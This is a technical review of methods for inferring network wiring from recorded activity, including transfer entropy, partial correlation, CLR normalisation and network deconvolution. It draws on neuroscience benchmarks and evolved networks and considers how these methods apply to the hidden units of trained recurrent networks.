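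One useful check is to run the fitted model and see whether it behaves like the original. *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity* applied this check to a linear model of a small biological circuit. The model neither recovered the known wiring nor generated the circuit's characteristic rhythm. This check can show that a model is wrong, but passing it would not prove that the links are right.

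Another approach is to decide which connections exist before estimating how strong they are. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that common procedures for fitting neural coupling have systematic errors, and that accurately selecting the connections first reduces them. This is less promising for a trained network in which nearly every weight is nonzero, because few connections can be left out.

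### Sampling far from equilibrium

Das and Fiete suggest pushing the circuit far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input, which need not target each neuron separately, and collecting data while it is in that state. An earlier version of the paper, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* (2019), also proposes injecting strong noise. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes Das and Fiete as saying that even simple correlations from enough such data could give much better estimates than sophisticated inference at equilibrium.

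A linear network shows why this can work. Suppose h(t+1) = W h(t) + ξ(t), where each unit receives independent noise of variance s². The covariance between the states at successive steps is WΣ, where Σ is the covariance of the units at a single step. At equilibrium,

Σ = s² ( I + WWᵀ + W²(W²)ᵀ + … ),

so it includes influences that have travelled along paths of every length. If one instead resets the network to a fixed state and lets it run for one step, the units differ from their expected values only by their own new noise. Then Σ is s²I, and the covariance with the following step is s²W. Each entry now reflects a single direct link.

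For example, suppose D keeps 0.95 of its previous value and drives both B and C with a weight of 1. At equilibrium, B's present value has a correlation of 0.87 with C's next value, although B has no link to C. One step after a reset, that correlation is zero and the correlation for the real link from D to C is 0.71, so the two can be told apart without conditioning.

Resetting a trained network is much easier than resetting a brain. If the network is deterministic, one also has to inject noise or vary the starting state. The noise result from Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, supports this approach. But the network may never enter the resulting states while performing its task, so the inferred links may not be the ones it normally uses.

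### What a recording can reveal at best

Some errors come from the recording itself, so no better method can remove them. Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues (2025), in *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks*, define a network's reconstructability as

Ψ = I(G; X) / H(G),

where G is the wiring and X the recording. H(G) is the number of bits needed to specify the wiring, and I(G; X) is how many of them the recording contains. An inference method has access only to X, so on average it cannot recover more than this share of the information.

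One study simulated networks of 100 nodes and 250 undirected links for 500 steps, using one model of spreading infection and one in which nodes tend to align with their neighbours. A method that knew the exact rules and parameters of the simulation ranked links more accurately than correlation, Granger causality or transfer entropy did. It still made errors, and it did no better than chance as the coupling between nodes approached zero. The comparison used pairwise transfer entropy, so it doesn't show how much conditioning would have helped.

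They also found that a wrong model can look more informative than the right one. For each model, they calculated how much the data narrowed down the possible wirings, as a percentage of the maximum possible. As they raised the assumed coupling above its true value of 0.3, this index kept rising while the inferred wiring became less accurate. For a recording of 1,462 neurons in a mouse brain, their best model had an index of about 67%, but with it they inferred only 2.35 links per neuron, while anatomical data suggest about 79 links.

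In a noiseless tanh network, how much of the wiring can be recovered depends on how many dimensions the activity occupies. Each unit's summed input is a weighted sum of the activations, so the recording constrains its weights only in the directions in which the activations vary. Suppose the activity of 64 units stays within 10 dimensions. The recording then determines only 10 combinations of each unit's 64 incoming weights and leaves 54 free. Many different matrices W would produce exactly the same run, and a longer recording of the same kind would not distinguish between them, but adding noise or using new starting states would.

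### How current methods cope with violated assumptions

*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests ten methods for inferring causal links from time series against 33 violated assumptions, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs. The violations include measurement noise, hidden common drivers, nonlinear effects, shared process noise and links that change over time. The networks had only five or seven variables, and the recordings had 250 or 1,000 steps.

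The error is the number of false and missing links divided by the number of real links, so a map with no links has an error of 1. Stein and colleagues set the threshold for each map at its most favourable value. The table gives average errors for links with a time lag.

| Method | Approach | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | Tests for conditional independence | 0.60 |
| Cross-correlation | Pairwise, no conditioning | 0.58 |
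| F-PCMCI | Shortlists sources by transfer entropy, then runs PCMCI | 0.50 |
| Linear Granger model | Regresses on all variables at once | 0.42 |
| VarLiNGAM | Linear model that also allows same-step links | 0.41 |
| Linear ensemble | Combines the maps from several methods | 0.36 |

PCMCI, which removes links by conditional tests much as a causation entropy search does, had a slightly higher error than plain correlation. Conditioning can still help, since the linear Granger model conditions on every variable and had a much lower error. But the test favored that model, because most of the simulated links were linear and regressing on seven variables is easy. With hundreds of hidden units, it would need far more data.

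In Stein and colleagues' tests, even the best single method made about four errors for every ten real links. Novelli and colleagues reported 98% precision and recall, but Stein and colleagues deliberately made conditions bad. They chose the severity levels so that, where possible, the correlation baseline fell to chance at the highest level. A trained network avoids many of these problems, such as measurement noise, missing data and hidden common drivers, but it may still have nonlinear effects, near-cancelling paths and statistics that change during a run. The overall average therefore probably overstates the error to expect in a trained network, though by an unknown amount.

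Knowing the time lag also improved accuracy in the benchmark. Limiting the search to lags shorter than the longest real one raised the linear Granger model's error from 0.42 to 0.78, while allowing lags that were too long raised it only to 0.47. In a plain recurrent network every direct link takes exactly one step, so this source of error disappears. However, recurrent networks are defined by feedback, and Stein and colleagues chose not to test violations of the assumption that a system has no feedback loops.

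### From simulated to trained networks

One can record every unit of a trained network exactly and at length as easily as in these simulations, and can inject the same kind of noise. The largest remaining differences are how densely the units are linked and how the weights arose.

When nearly every pair of hidden units has a direct link, even random guessing gives a precision close to 100%, and specificity is calculated from very few absent links. The important measure is then how well a method ranks the links by strength. Most of the simulations by Novelli and his colleagues can't test this, because all the links into a node had the same weight.

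Density can also make individual links much harder to detect. In Novelli and colleagues' random networks, the incoming weights of each node added up to 0.4. If a node has three equal links, each has a weight of 0.13 and, in a linear network with independent noise, a score of at least 0.013 bits. If it has 63, each has a weight of 0.006 and the minimum score is 0.00003 bits. Detecting such a link would take over 400 times as many steps. Links in a trained network may be easier to detect, because the weights have both signs and can be larger without making the activity grow out of control. At a weight of 0.125, the minimum score is 0.011 bits, close to that in the sparse network.

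The effect of training is harder to account for, because none of these networks learned a task. Their weights were random, uniform or taken from anatomy, and independent noise usually kept the nodes from synchronizing. Learning may confine activity to a few dimensions and make groups of units highly correlated, and Das and Fiete found systematic errors under these conditions. Sun and Bollt's oscillators had no noise, but they were chaotic, which produced variation that a trained network might lack.

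The failures in these tests are therefore more likely than the successes to recur in trained networks. If pairwise transfer entropy finds a false link in a fully recorded chain of three nodes, it will probably find many among hidden units. High recall in a sparse random network is much weaker evidence that recall will be high in a trained one. To isolate the effect of training, one could inject the same noise into a network before and after it learns its task and compare how well the scores rank its weights.

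## Normalising and combining scores in the calcium-imaging benchmark

Conditioning on individual units takes long recordings and a lot of computation. A less demanding approach scores every pair of units separately, then corrects each score by comparing it with the others. In 2014 a public contest, the connectomics challenge, tested methods of both kinds on simulated calcium-imaging recordings whose wiring the organisers knew. Correcting pairwise scores improved the inferred maps, but the winners conditioned on all the other neurons at once. Only part of the correction procedure suits hidden units.

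### The challenge

Each of the main datasets came from 1,000 simulated neurons joined by about 15,000 directed links, or 1.5% of the possible number (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014, *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging*). Each neuron had 179,500 fluorescence readings, taken every 20 milliseconds for about an hour. Entrants ranked all 999,000 ordered pairs of neurons by how likely the first was to link to the second. The organisers scored each ranking by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

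When links are rare, a ranking can have a high AUC even if its top-ranked links are mostly false. For example, a ranking could put 15,000 absent links first, then all 15,000 real ones, then the remaining absent links. Its AUC would be 0.985, because most absent links still rank below the real ones. But at least half of the links accepted from the top of the list would be false, whatever the cutoff, and the AUPR would be only 0.31. Guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.015 in these networks.

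The simulator came from *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* (Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues, 2012). Its neurons fire when their input crosses a threshold, and occasionally most of them fire together in a burst. The simulator also reproduces two defects of real recordings, and an earlier version of the paper, *Model-free reconstruction of neuronal network connectivity from calcium imaging signals* (2012), gives the equations for both.

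The calcium-imaging recordings have two defects, light scattering and slow sampling. Scattering adds some of each neuron's light to its neighbours' readings, so neighbours look correlated whether or not they are linked. A neuron in the same place would add 15% of its own signal, and one 0.15 mm away adds 5.5%. Sampling is slow because each frame lasts 20 milliseconds, while a spike takes only 2 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, so a chain of several neurons can fire within a single frame. The fluorescence then takes about a second to fade.

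### Generalised transfer entropy

The organisers' baseline method was generalised transfer entropy, which Stetter and colleagues designed for recordings like these. Let x_i(t) be the change in neuron i's fluorescence from one frame to the next, sorted into three bins, and let g(t) be the average fluorescence of the whole population. With two frames of history, the score is

GTE(i→j) = I( x_j(t+1); x_i(t+1), x_i(t) | x_j(t), x_j(t−1) ), using only frames where g(t+1) < g*.

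This differs from ordinary transfer entropy in two ways. The source's history includes the frame being predicted, x_i(t+1), because a spike and its effect often fall in the same frame. The threshold g* also excludes frames in which the whole population is very active. Stetter and colleagues call this conditioning, but it only selects which frames to use. The formula doesn't condition on the activity of any third neuron, so it cannot remove an influence that passes through one. The advantage is that each score involves only five three-valued variables, and an hour of recording samples their 243 possible combinations well.

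Leaving out bursts matters because nearly every neuron fires at once during a burst, so activity reflects the state of the network more than any one link. In one simulated network, Stetter and colleagues divided the frames into seven ranges by average fluorescence. Using all the frames from the lowest range, they found about 70% of the real links at a threshold that also accepted 10% of the pairs with no link. Using frames from the two highest ranges, they found about 10%, which is no better than chance.

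Both changes were necessary for good results. Ordinary transfer entropy did worse than guessing, largely because it handled delayed effects incorrectly. Either change alone made it clearly better than guessing. With both, it found up to 75% of links in one type of network and typically 60% in another, again while wrongly counting 10% of absent links as present.

Many mediated links remained. In one network of 100 neurons, Stetter and colleagues kept the links with the top 10% of scores, of which about 600 were real and 400 false. Where A drove B and B drove C, but A did not drive C directly, the resulting map included a link from A to C about 20% of the time. The rate for all absent links was about 5%, given the network's average density. Some of the excess may come from light scattering, because linked neurons in this network tended to be close together.

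The method was also poor at finding the direction of links. In another network, only 4% of the one-way links ranked in the top 10% of scores, fewer than a random ranking would place there. When the method did find a one-way link, it usually reported the reverse link too. Stetter and colleagues expect faster recording to help, and in a trained network one can record every update.

In *Transfer Entropy Reconstruction and Labeling of Neuronal Connections from Simulated Calcium Imaging*, Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues (2014) extended the method to networks with inhibitory neurons. They could infer both excitatory and inhibitory links if neurons fired often enough between bursts. This is encouraging for hidden units, whose weights can be positive or negative.

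### Correcting pairwise scores with CLR

*Efficient combination of pairwise feature networks* (Bellot and Meyer, 2014) describes a three-step procedure meant to remove the remaining indirect links without conditioning on individual neurons.

1. Compute generalised transfer entropy in both directions for each pair, and keep the smaller value as the pair's score, S_ij.
2. Normalise the scores with CLR, the context likelihood of relatedness.
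3. Do the same for three other measures of similarity, and add the four normalised scores.

CLR compares a pair's score with the other scores of the two neurons involved. If μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of neuron i's scores with all other neurons, then

z_i = max( 0, (S_ij − μ_i) / σ_i )

z_ij = √( z_i² + z_j² ).

The same score can therefore be high for one pair and ordinary for another. A score of 0.3 is five standard deviations above the mean for a neuron whose scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but it is below the mean and counts as zero for a neuron whose scores average 0.4.

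In a chain where B links A and C, CLR can almost eliminate the mediated A–C link without testing whether B explains it. Suppose A–B and B–C have scores of 0.74, A–C has 0.38, and a fourth unit, D, has a score of zero with all three. A's scores are then 0.74, 0.38 and 0, with a mean of 0.373 and a standard deviation of 0.302. The A–B score is 1.21 standard deviations above A's mean and 0.71 above B's, so its normalised score is 1.40. The A–C score is 0.02 standard deviations above the mean for both A and C, so its normalised score is 0.03.

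But this result depends on D. With ten isolated units instead of one, most of A's scores are zero, so 0.38 is high by comparison. The normalised scores become 3.68 for A–B and 1.83 for A–C, almost the same ratio as before normalising. With 100 isolated units they are 11.4 and 6.4, so A–C looks slightly stronger relative to A–B than in the raw scores. CLR suppresses a mediated link only if its score is typical for the units it joins.

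This may often be true in the challenge networks. Each neuron has about 15 direct targets, and each of those has about 15 more, so up to about 225 neurons are two links away. Mediated scores could then make up much of the background.

CLR originated in genetics. Faith, Hayete and colleagues (2007) used it in *Large-Scale Mapping and Validation of Escherichia coli Transcriptional Regulation* to infer which genes regulate others. Its average precision was 36% higher than that of the next-best method they tested. They attribute the gain mainly to CLR removing "promiscuous" cases, in which one gene varies weakly with many others. Such cases can arise when the experiments cover too few conditions to separate direct from indirect influence. They note that CLR assumes regulatory networks are sparse, so most of a gene's scores are background.

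### What the combination achieved

The other three measures in Bellot and Meyer's procedure compare the fluorescence signals directly:

- The correlation between two signals, using only frames in which at least one of them is in its highest 0.1%.
- The mean squared difference between the two signals, after scaling, in the 0.1% of frames where they differ most.
- The range of the difference between the signals, reversed so that a small range gives a high score.

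Bellot and Meyer expected an indirect link to score highly on some measures but not on others, so that adding the scores would lower its rank. They compared their method with rank averaging, which adds each link's positions in the separate rankings. The table gives average AUPRs calculated from their results for individual networks.

| Method | Ten networks of 1,000 neurons | Six networks of 100 neurons | All sixteen |
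|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures, normalised and added | 0.246 | 0.353 | 0.286 |
| Generalised transfer entropy alone | 0.155 | 0.354 | 0.229 |
| Rank averaging | 0.151 | 0.287 | 0.202 |

The whole gain came from the large networks, where the combination had a higher AUPR than generalised transfer entropy on every one. It did worse on four of the six small networks, with an AUPR of 0.180 against 0.242 in one case. Many trained networks have a hidden layer closer in size to the small networks, although density and dynamics may matter more than size.

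It is unclear how much of the gain comes from CLR, because Bellot and Meyer's main comparison does not include CLR-normalised generalised transfer entropy on its own. Rank averaging did worse than generalised transfer entropy alone, so simply adding weaker measures does not help. But the rank-averaging version also used the original, directed scores, so normalisation is not the only difference between it and their method.

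They also chose the three extra measures partly by checking which ones matched the known wiring of the provided networks, so the AUPRs may be somewhat too high. On the challenge's hidden test networks, their AUC was 0.904, which would have ranked 30th.

The procedure at least takes little compute. Generalised transfer entropy took about 21 hours for a large network, the other three measures took about an hour and a half in total, and CLR was almost instantaneous. Tao, Lin and Feng (2015) also pooled several measures in *Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity via Metric Score Pooling and Regularization*, but they replaced generalised transfer entropy with a broader family of measures, some of which worked better during bursts.

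### The winning method: partial correlation

Sutera and colleagues won the challenge with an AUC of 0.942. They used partial correlation, which measures how strongly two neurons are correlated once the activity of all the others is known. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the recorded signals,

p_ij = −(Σ⁻¹)_ij / √( (Σ⁻¹)_ii (Σ⁻¹)_jj ).

For a Gaussian chain in which A–B and B–C have correlations of 0.8 and A–C has 0.64, the partial correlation is 0.62 for A–B and exactly zero for A–C. The correlations of 0.8 and 0.64 correspond to the 0.74 and 0.38 bits in the CLR example. Unlike CLR scores, partial correlations don't change when isolated units are added.

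On the four main training networks, Sutera and colleagues' tuned method had an average AUPR of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for Bellot and Meyer's combination. Both conditioning and filtering contributed to this result. On the raw fluorescence, partial correlation had an AUPR of only 0.07, less than half that of ordinary correlation on filtered signals. It rose to 0.32 when they first smoothed each signal, took the difference between successive frames, set small values to zero and gave less weight to spikes during bursts. The activations of a trained network have no fluorescence to filter out, so this part of the gain does not apply to them.

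Two later refinements may be more useful for hidden units. Sutera and colleagues raised the AUPR to 0.35 by replacing the inverse of the covariance matrix with an approximation based on its 800 largest principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most. This approximation should help most when activity occupies only a few dimensions, because the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix become the largest eigenvalues of its inverse, as *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes. Averaging the partial correlations over many filter settings raised the AUPR further, to 0.39. One could similarly average transfer entropy over several numbers of bins.

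Partial correlation doesn't give the direction of a link, and the winners lost little by ignoring direction. On one of the networks, a map that identified every linked pair correctly but gave no directions would have an AUC of 0.995 and an AUPR of 0.789. When Sutera and colleagues added a small correction for which neuron fired first, both scores rose by at most 0.001. Success in the challenge is therefore almost no evidence that a method can find the direction of a link.

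Ignoring time order can also create false links. Suppose A and B are independent, each with variance 1, and D is their sum in the same frame plus noise of variance 1. A and B are uncorrelated, but for a given value of D, a higher A implies a lower B. Their partial correlation given D is −0.5, compared with 0.71 for each of the real links, A to D and B to D. In a purely excitatory network one can ignore negative scores, but between hidden units a negative score might be a real link with a negative weight.

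For hidden units, it is better to correlate the source's present value with the target's next value, conditioning on the present values of all the other units. This gives the link a direction and avoids conditioning on a common effect of the source and target. For Gaussian variables, this partial correlation is equivalent to conditional transfer entropy, so the winning method, adapted in this way, also conditions on individual units.

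### Network deconvolution and global silencing

Two other methods correct all the scores at once, using the whole score matrix. Network deconvolution assumes that each observed score is the sum of a direct effect and indirect effects along paths of every length. If G contains the direct effects, then

G_obs = G + G² + G³ + … = G (I − G)⁻¹, so G = G_obs (I + G_obs)⁻¹.

The entry of G² for A and C sums the products of direct effects along two-step paths, such as A–B times B–C. The method is therefore exact only if indirect effects equal such products. *High-dimensional structure learning of binary pairwise Markov networks* (2019) notes that this does not hold in general, although deconvolution has performed well on several real problems.

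Transfer entropy in bits does not follow the product rule even in a simple chain, A–B–C. The product of the two direct scores is 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55, but the observed score for A–C is 0.38. Deconvolution therefore subtracts too much, leaving −0.95 for A–C and 2.60 for A–B. Multiplying all the scores by 0.69 beforehand would make A–C zero, but choosing that factor requires already knowing that A and C are not directly linked.

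In practice, users set the factor by a general rule. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026), which applies deconvolution to links between proteins, derives an upper limit from the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the score matrix. For the chain, that limit is 0.38. Deconvolution at this setting reduces the A–C score from 51% to 27% of the A–B score.

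If we use correlations instead of bits, the rule does hold for the chain, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Deconvolution without rescaling then gives zero for A–C. It amounts to inverting the correlation matrix, so here it finds the same links as partial correlation.

Sulaimanov and Koeppl (2016), in *Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods*, studied the scaling factor in more detail. Some values remove a real link but keep indirect ones. In a simulated chain of six nodes, the best factor depended on the length of the indirect link.

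*Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems* (2017) describes global silencing as extracting local responses from global ones. C's global response to A is how much C changes when A changes, by any route. Its local response is how much it changes when A changes and every other node is held fixed. The global response is the sum, over all nodes that act on C, of C's local response to each node times that node's global response to A. Treating the chain's correlations as global responses and solving the resulting equations gives C a local response of 0.8 to B and zero to A.

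*Network link prediction by global silencing of indirect correlations* reports that silencing predicted known gene regulation in *E. coli* over 50% better than correlation, but only 6% better than mutual information. The smaller figure is probably the better guide here, because transfer entropy is a form of mutual information. Sulaimanov and Koeppl found that both silencing and deconvolution could widen the gap between the scores of direct and indirect links when the direct links already scored higher. Both methods failed when some indirect links scored higher than direct ones.

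Recurrent networks cause further problems for deconvolution. The infinite sum converges only if every eigenvalue of G has a magnitude below 1, as *MR2G* points out. A linear network with a unit that holds a value indefinitely has an eigenvalue of 1, so the sum diverges. Feedback loops also give each unit an indirect effect on itself, which belongs on the diagonal of the score matrix. Pairwise methods leave the diagonal empty. *Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* explains that filling it with zeros is correct when there are no loops, but a recurrent layer nearly always has them.

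Conditioning on selected nodes may be a better use of the extra computation. *Effective network inference through multivariate information transfer estimation* (2018) proposes a stepwise method for doing this as an alternative to silencing and deconvolution and reports that it outperformed existing methods on simulated networks.

### Applying the procedure to hidden units

The same-frame term in generalised transfer entropy would produce false connections in a plain recurrent network. Hidden units never act on each other within a step, but units with a common driver can still be correlated within a step. Suppose A is a fair coin, and B and C each copy its previous value with a 10% error rate. The one-step transfer entropy between B and C is zero, which is correct because neither drives the other. Including the same step raises it to 0.32 bits in both directions.

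Selecting time steps by the state of the network is more useful. The average activation is a poor guide to that state, because it can be zero when half the units are near 1 and half are near −1. One could instead analyse the phases of a task separately, such as when the network receives an input and when it holds that input in memory.

Keeping the smaller of the two directions' scores discards the directional information that transfer entropy is meant to provide. In a one-way chain of hidden units driven by independent noise, each reverse score is zero, so this step would delete every link. In a dense layer, both directions usually exist, but their weights can differ greatly. If the weight is 0.5 one way and 0.05 the other, and the scores are small, the pair's score falls to about a hundredth of the stronger link's. Bellot and Meyer needed symmetric scores for CLR, and slow sampling made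 the two directions hard to tell apart anyway, but neither reason applies to a trained network.

CLR itself can be made directional. Faith and colleagues already compare each score with two separate backgrounds, one for the regulating gene and one for its target. For hidden units, one would compare T(i→j) with all the scores into j and with all the scores out of i:

z_in = ( T(i→j) − mean of T(k→j) over k ) / their standard deviation

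z_out = ( T(i→j) − mean of T(i→k) over k ) / their standard deviation.

In the four-unit example, let the scores be 0.74 for A→B and B→C, 0.38 for A→C and zero otherwise. Combining z_in and z_out as CLR does gives 1.86 for both real links and 0.03 for the mediated one, and preserves the directions. The result still depends on the number of isolated units, so it would be safer to use normalisation alongside conditioning than in place of it.

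Density is the more serious problem. CLR treats an average score as background, but in a dense layer an average score usually belongs to a real link. If every weight is nonzero and drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, and each score is proportional to the square of its weight, about 68% of scores are below the mean. Roughly 47% of links would be below the mean for both the source and the target, and CLR would give all of these real links a score of zero. Adding z_in and z_out without replacing negative values by zero would at least still rank these links.

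Normalising also changes what the ranking means. A link of 0.02 bits into a target whose scores average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a z_in of 2. A link of 0.2 bits into a target whose scores average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has a z_in of only 1, although it carries ten times as much information. The raw scores are better for finding the links that carry the most information.

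If the aim is to compare weights, however, z_in can correct for noise. In the earlier table of noise levels, links with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 scored 3.99 and 2.99 bits at one level, and 7.30 and 6.30 bits at a tenth of it. If two targets each receive such a pair of links, but one has a tenth of the other's noise, even the weaker link into the quieter target has a higher raw score than the stronger link into the noisier one. Subtracting each target's mean score leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for both targets, so links with equal weights have equal scores. Hidden units could differ in noise like this if the analysis leaves out an input that affects some units more than others. The correction requires finite scores, so it does not work for a noiseless network with continuous activations.

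The three extra measures are the least suitable part of the procedure for hidden units, because Bellot and Meyer chose them for fluorescence signals with brief peaks. A saturated tanh unit may stay near its maximum for thousands of steps, so its highest 0.1% of values have no special meaning. The range measure fails for negative weights because, if B is always the negative of A, their difference has a wide range and the pair scores as dissimilar. This measure also gives a high score to two units whose values barely change, whether or not they are linked.

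One could instead combine pairwise transfer entropy, conditional transfer entropy and lagged partial correlation, then use a plain network's weights to test whether the combination ranks links better than each score alone. Combining scores helps only when their errors differ, and these three may well share errors because strongly correlated units can distort all of them.

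## Transfer entropy compared with the wiring of trained and evolved networks

Few studies have tested transfer entropy on networks that learned or evolved to do a task, and only one compares it with the wiring link by link. That study used small, evolved networks and pairwise transfer entropy, and most of the links it inferred were false. The other studies measure something related, such as how much the network's performance depends on a weight.

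### Evolved networks of binary neurons

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested networks called Markov Brains. Each had 16 binary neurons joined by logic gates that each read two neurons and wrote to one. A genome specified the gates and their connections. Over 10,000 generations, a genetic algorithm mutated the genomes and favoured those that performed best. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks and kept the networks with perfect scores, 98 for motion detection and 71 for sound localisation.

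In the motion task, each of two sensors either detects a stimulus or doesn't at two successive moments, which gives 16 patterns. The network classifies the stimulus as moving one way, moving the other way or staying still. In the sound task, a sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the network classifies the sound as coming from one of five directions.

The recording conditions were close to ideal because the neurons were already binary, the recording covered all of them without error, and every direct influence took one step. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami found the true links by combining the gate connections with a table of all 65,536 possible network states, which let them exclude neurons that feed a gate without affecting its output. They counted any pairwise transfer entropy above zero as an inferred link.

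| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Absent links reported as real (false-alarm rate) | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Real links found, per network | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links, per network | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Share of inferred links that were real | 26% | 18% |

The last row follows from the two above it. These networks have only about 9 and 13 real links, out of 256 possible ones if we count links from a neuron to itself. Guessing would be right about 4% or 5% of the time, so transfer entropy did carry information about the wiring. Even so, about four in five of the links shown in the sound-localisation maps are wrong.

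The false-alarm rates also understate the method's errors, because many neurons never changed. The motion networks had 7.9 gates on average and the sound networks 9.1, and each gate writes to one neuron. Counting the two sensors, only about 10 or 11 neurons per network could vary, and a constant neuron can't have a false link. Among the pairs that could have a false link, the false-alarm rates were roughly 20% for the motion networks and 40% for the sound networks.

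### Why most of the inferred links were false

The recordings were very short. Sixteen motion patterns with four snapshots each give 64 snapshots, but only 48 transitions from one state to the next. Five sound patterns give 20 snapshots and 15 transitions. For two neurons that behave like independent fair coins, chance would produce an average transfer entropy estimate of about 0.03 bits from 48 transitions and 0.1 bits from 15. With a threshold of zero, almost any chance association counts as a link, which fits the higher false-alarm rate in the sound task.

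Recording for longer would not have helped, because the networks are deterministic and start every trial in the same state. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami note that using a longer history would reduce the false links but also miss more real ones.

Timing can create false links too. Suppose neuron A fires only in the second snapshot of every trial and neuron B only in the third, and neither affects the other. The transfer entropy between them is still 0.67 bits in both directions, because time acts as a common driver. Some of the inferred links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that had influenced it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that periodic signals could cause this.

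The scores were pairwise, so some of the false links probably came from indirect influences or common drivers. The paper suggests higher-order conditional transfer entropy as a possible remedy, though it takes considerable computation. It would probably have failed on these recordings anyway, because the 15 sound transitions start from at most 15 different states. The other neurons' values will therefore usually determine the source neuron's value, and most real links would score zero.

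The missed links have a different cause, the exclusive-or problem. When both inputs are fair coins, an AND gate's output has an entropy of 0.81 bits and each input has a transfer entropy of 0.31 bits to it, which leaves a shortfall of 0.19 bits. For an exclusive-or gate, the shortfall is the whole bit. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed each gate in turn to find the ones the task needed, and calculated an average shortfall per needed gate of 0.25 bits for motion and 0.34 bits for sound. Only exclusive-or and its negation can have a shortfall above 0.19 bits, so they must have made up between 8% and 25% of the needed gates in the motion networks, and between 19% and 34% in the sound networks.

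Yet the sound networks, which had the larger shortfall, also had the higher share of real links found. A likely explanation is that short recordings give even an exclusive-or input a score above zero by chance. If so, some of the real links were found by chance, and the 78.7% figure overstates the method's ability to find links.

The exclusive-or problem may matter less for tanh units, which add their inputs. The small number of distinct runs is more likely to be a problem for trained networks too, because many of them also receive a limited set of symbolic inputs. Injecting process noise into those networks can produce new data from repeated inputs, but Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did not inject noise into theirs.

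### Transfer entropy and the importance of a weight

Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, studied networks much closer to the plain recurrent network, with four inputs, 16 recurrent tanh units and eight outputs. The networks had to classify a block as small or large, left or right, and bright or dark, with one output for each of the eight combinations. The block appeared for two of four time steps, either early, in the middle or late. Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by backpropagation and 50 with a genetic algorithm, and all of them reached perfect performance.

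They then compared the transfer entropy from one unit to another with the importance of the weight between them. They measured importance by how much the network's performance fell on average when they added a random offset to the weight at every step. The offset ranged from zero to an upper limit, which they raised from 0 to 4. In 2020, they had found no correlation between the two measures and no difference between the training methods. In 2022, they extended the comparison to sets of 1 to 15 source units acting on one target, and again found no correlation at any set size.

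The reason more likely lies in what the two measures capture than in too few comparisons. The study sampled 100 source sets of each size from each network, or 5,000 for each training method. If those samples were independent, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant.

Adding an offset r to the weight W_ji changes the target's summed input by r h_i(t), whatever the weight was before. A weight of zero can therefore be as "important" as a weight of 1, as long as the source is active and the target matters to the output. The measure describes how well the network tolerates a disturbance at that connection, but gives little information about how strongly the existing link drives the target. A strong link into a unit that has no effect on the output would also count as unimportant, although it meets the definition of a direct link.

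The transfer entropy also has problems. Hintze and Adami converted each unit's activations to 0 or 1 by thresholding them at their median. A unit that moves between 0.90 and 0.92 then looks the same as one that moves between −1 and 1, so the score does not reflect the size of the influence. They also conditioned only on the target's own past, not on the input or the other units.

For large source sets, the score stops depending on the weights because there is too little data. The 24 different four-step sequences give fewer than 100 transitions, while fifteen binary sources, together with the target's present and next values, have 131,072 possible combinations. Nearly every distinct state of the network then has its own combination, so the sources seem to predict the target almost perfectly. The estimate approaches all of the uncertainty that remains about the target's next value once its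 present value is known.

Short recordings also complicate their main positive result. Transfer entropy per source unit was highest for sets of two in the networks trained by backpropagation and sets of three in the evolved ones. This could mean that sources act synergistically, but some of the rise with set size may be estimation error. With 96 transitions, chance alone would give about 0.015 bits for one independent source and 0.1 bits for three, which is more than twice as much per source. Estimation error would not obviously explain the difference between the training methods, though.

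Hintze and Adami find it odd that information flow was unrelated to a connection's weight, given that transfer entropy matched the wiring reasonably well in Markov Brains. The results are compatible, because the Markov Brain study tested whether a link exists and the other study tested whether disturbing a link hurts performance. Neither study compared transfer entropy with the size of the weights in a tanh network.

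### How pairs of hidden units inform the output

Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) come closer to that comparison in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, although their target is the output. They developed an estimator of a partial information decomposition for continuous variables. The unique information from A about D, relative to B, is the smallest value of I(A; D | B) over all joint distributions of A, B and D that keep the joint distribution of A and D and that of B and D fixed. Applying an increasing function to each variable separately does not change this value, so it is the same for an activation as for the summed input inside the tanh.

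Pakman and colleagues applied this to networks with five recurrent tanh units and one output. The input was a point from one of 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters around a circle, with neighbouring clusters in opposite classes. With four clusters, this is the exclusive-or problem, and more clusters make it harder. The network received the point once and had to output its class ten steps later. They then measured how much information each pair of hidden units, one step before the answer, carried about the output.

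On average, unique, redundant and synergistic information all grew as the task became harder, but individual networks solved the same task differently. Networks with more unique information than synergy contained units that could classify a large part of the input space alone. Networks with more synergy had no such units, and the class depended on combinations of units. Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can therefore give quite different maps.

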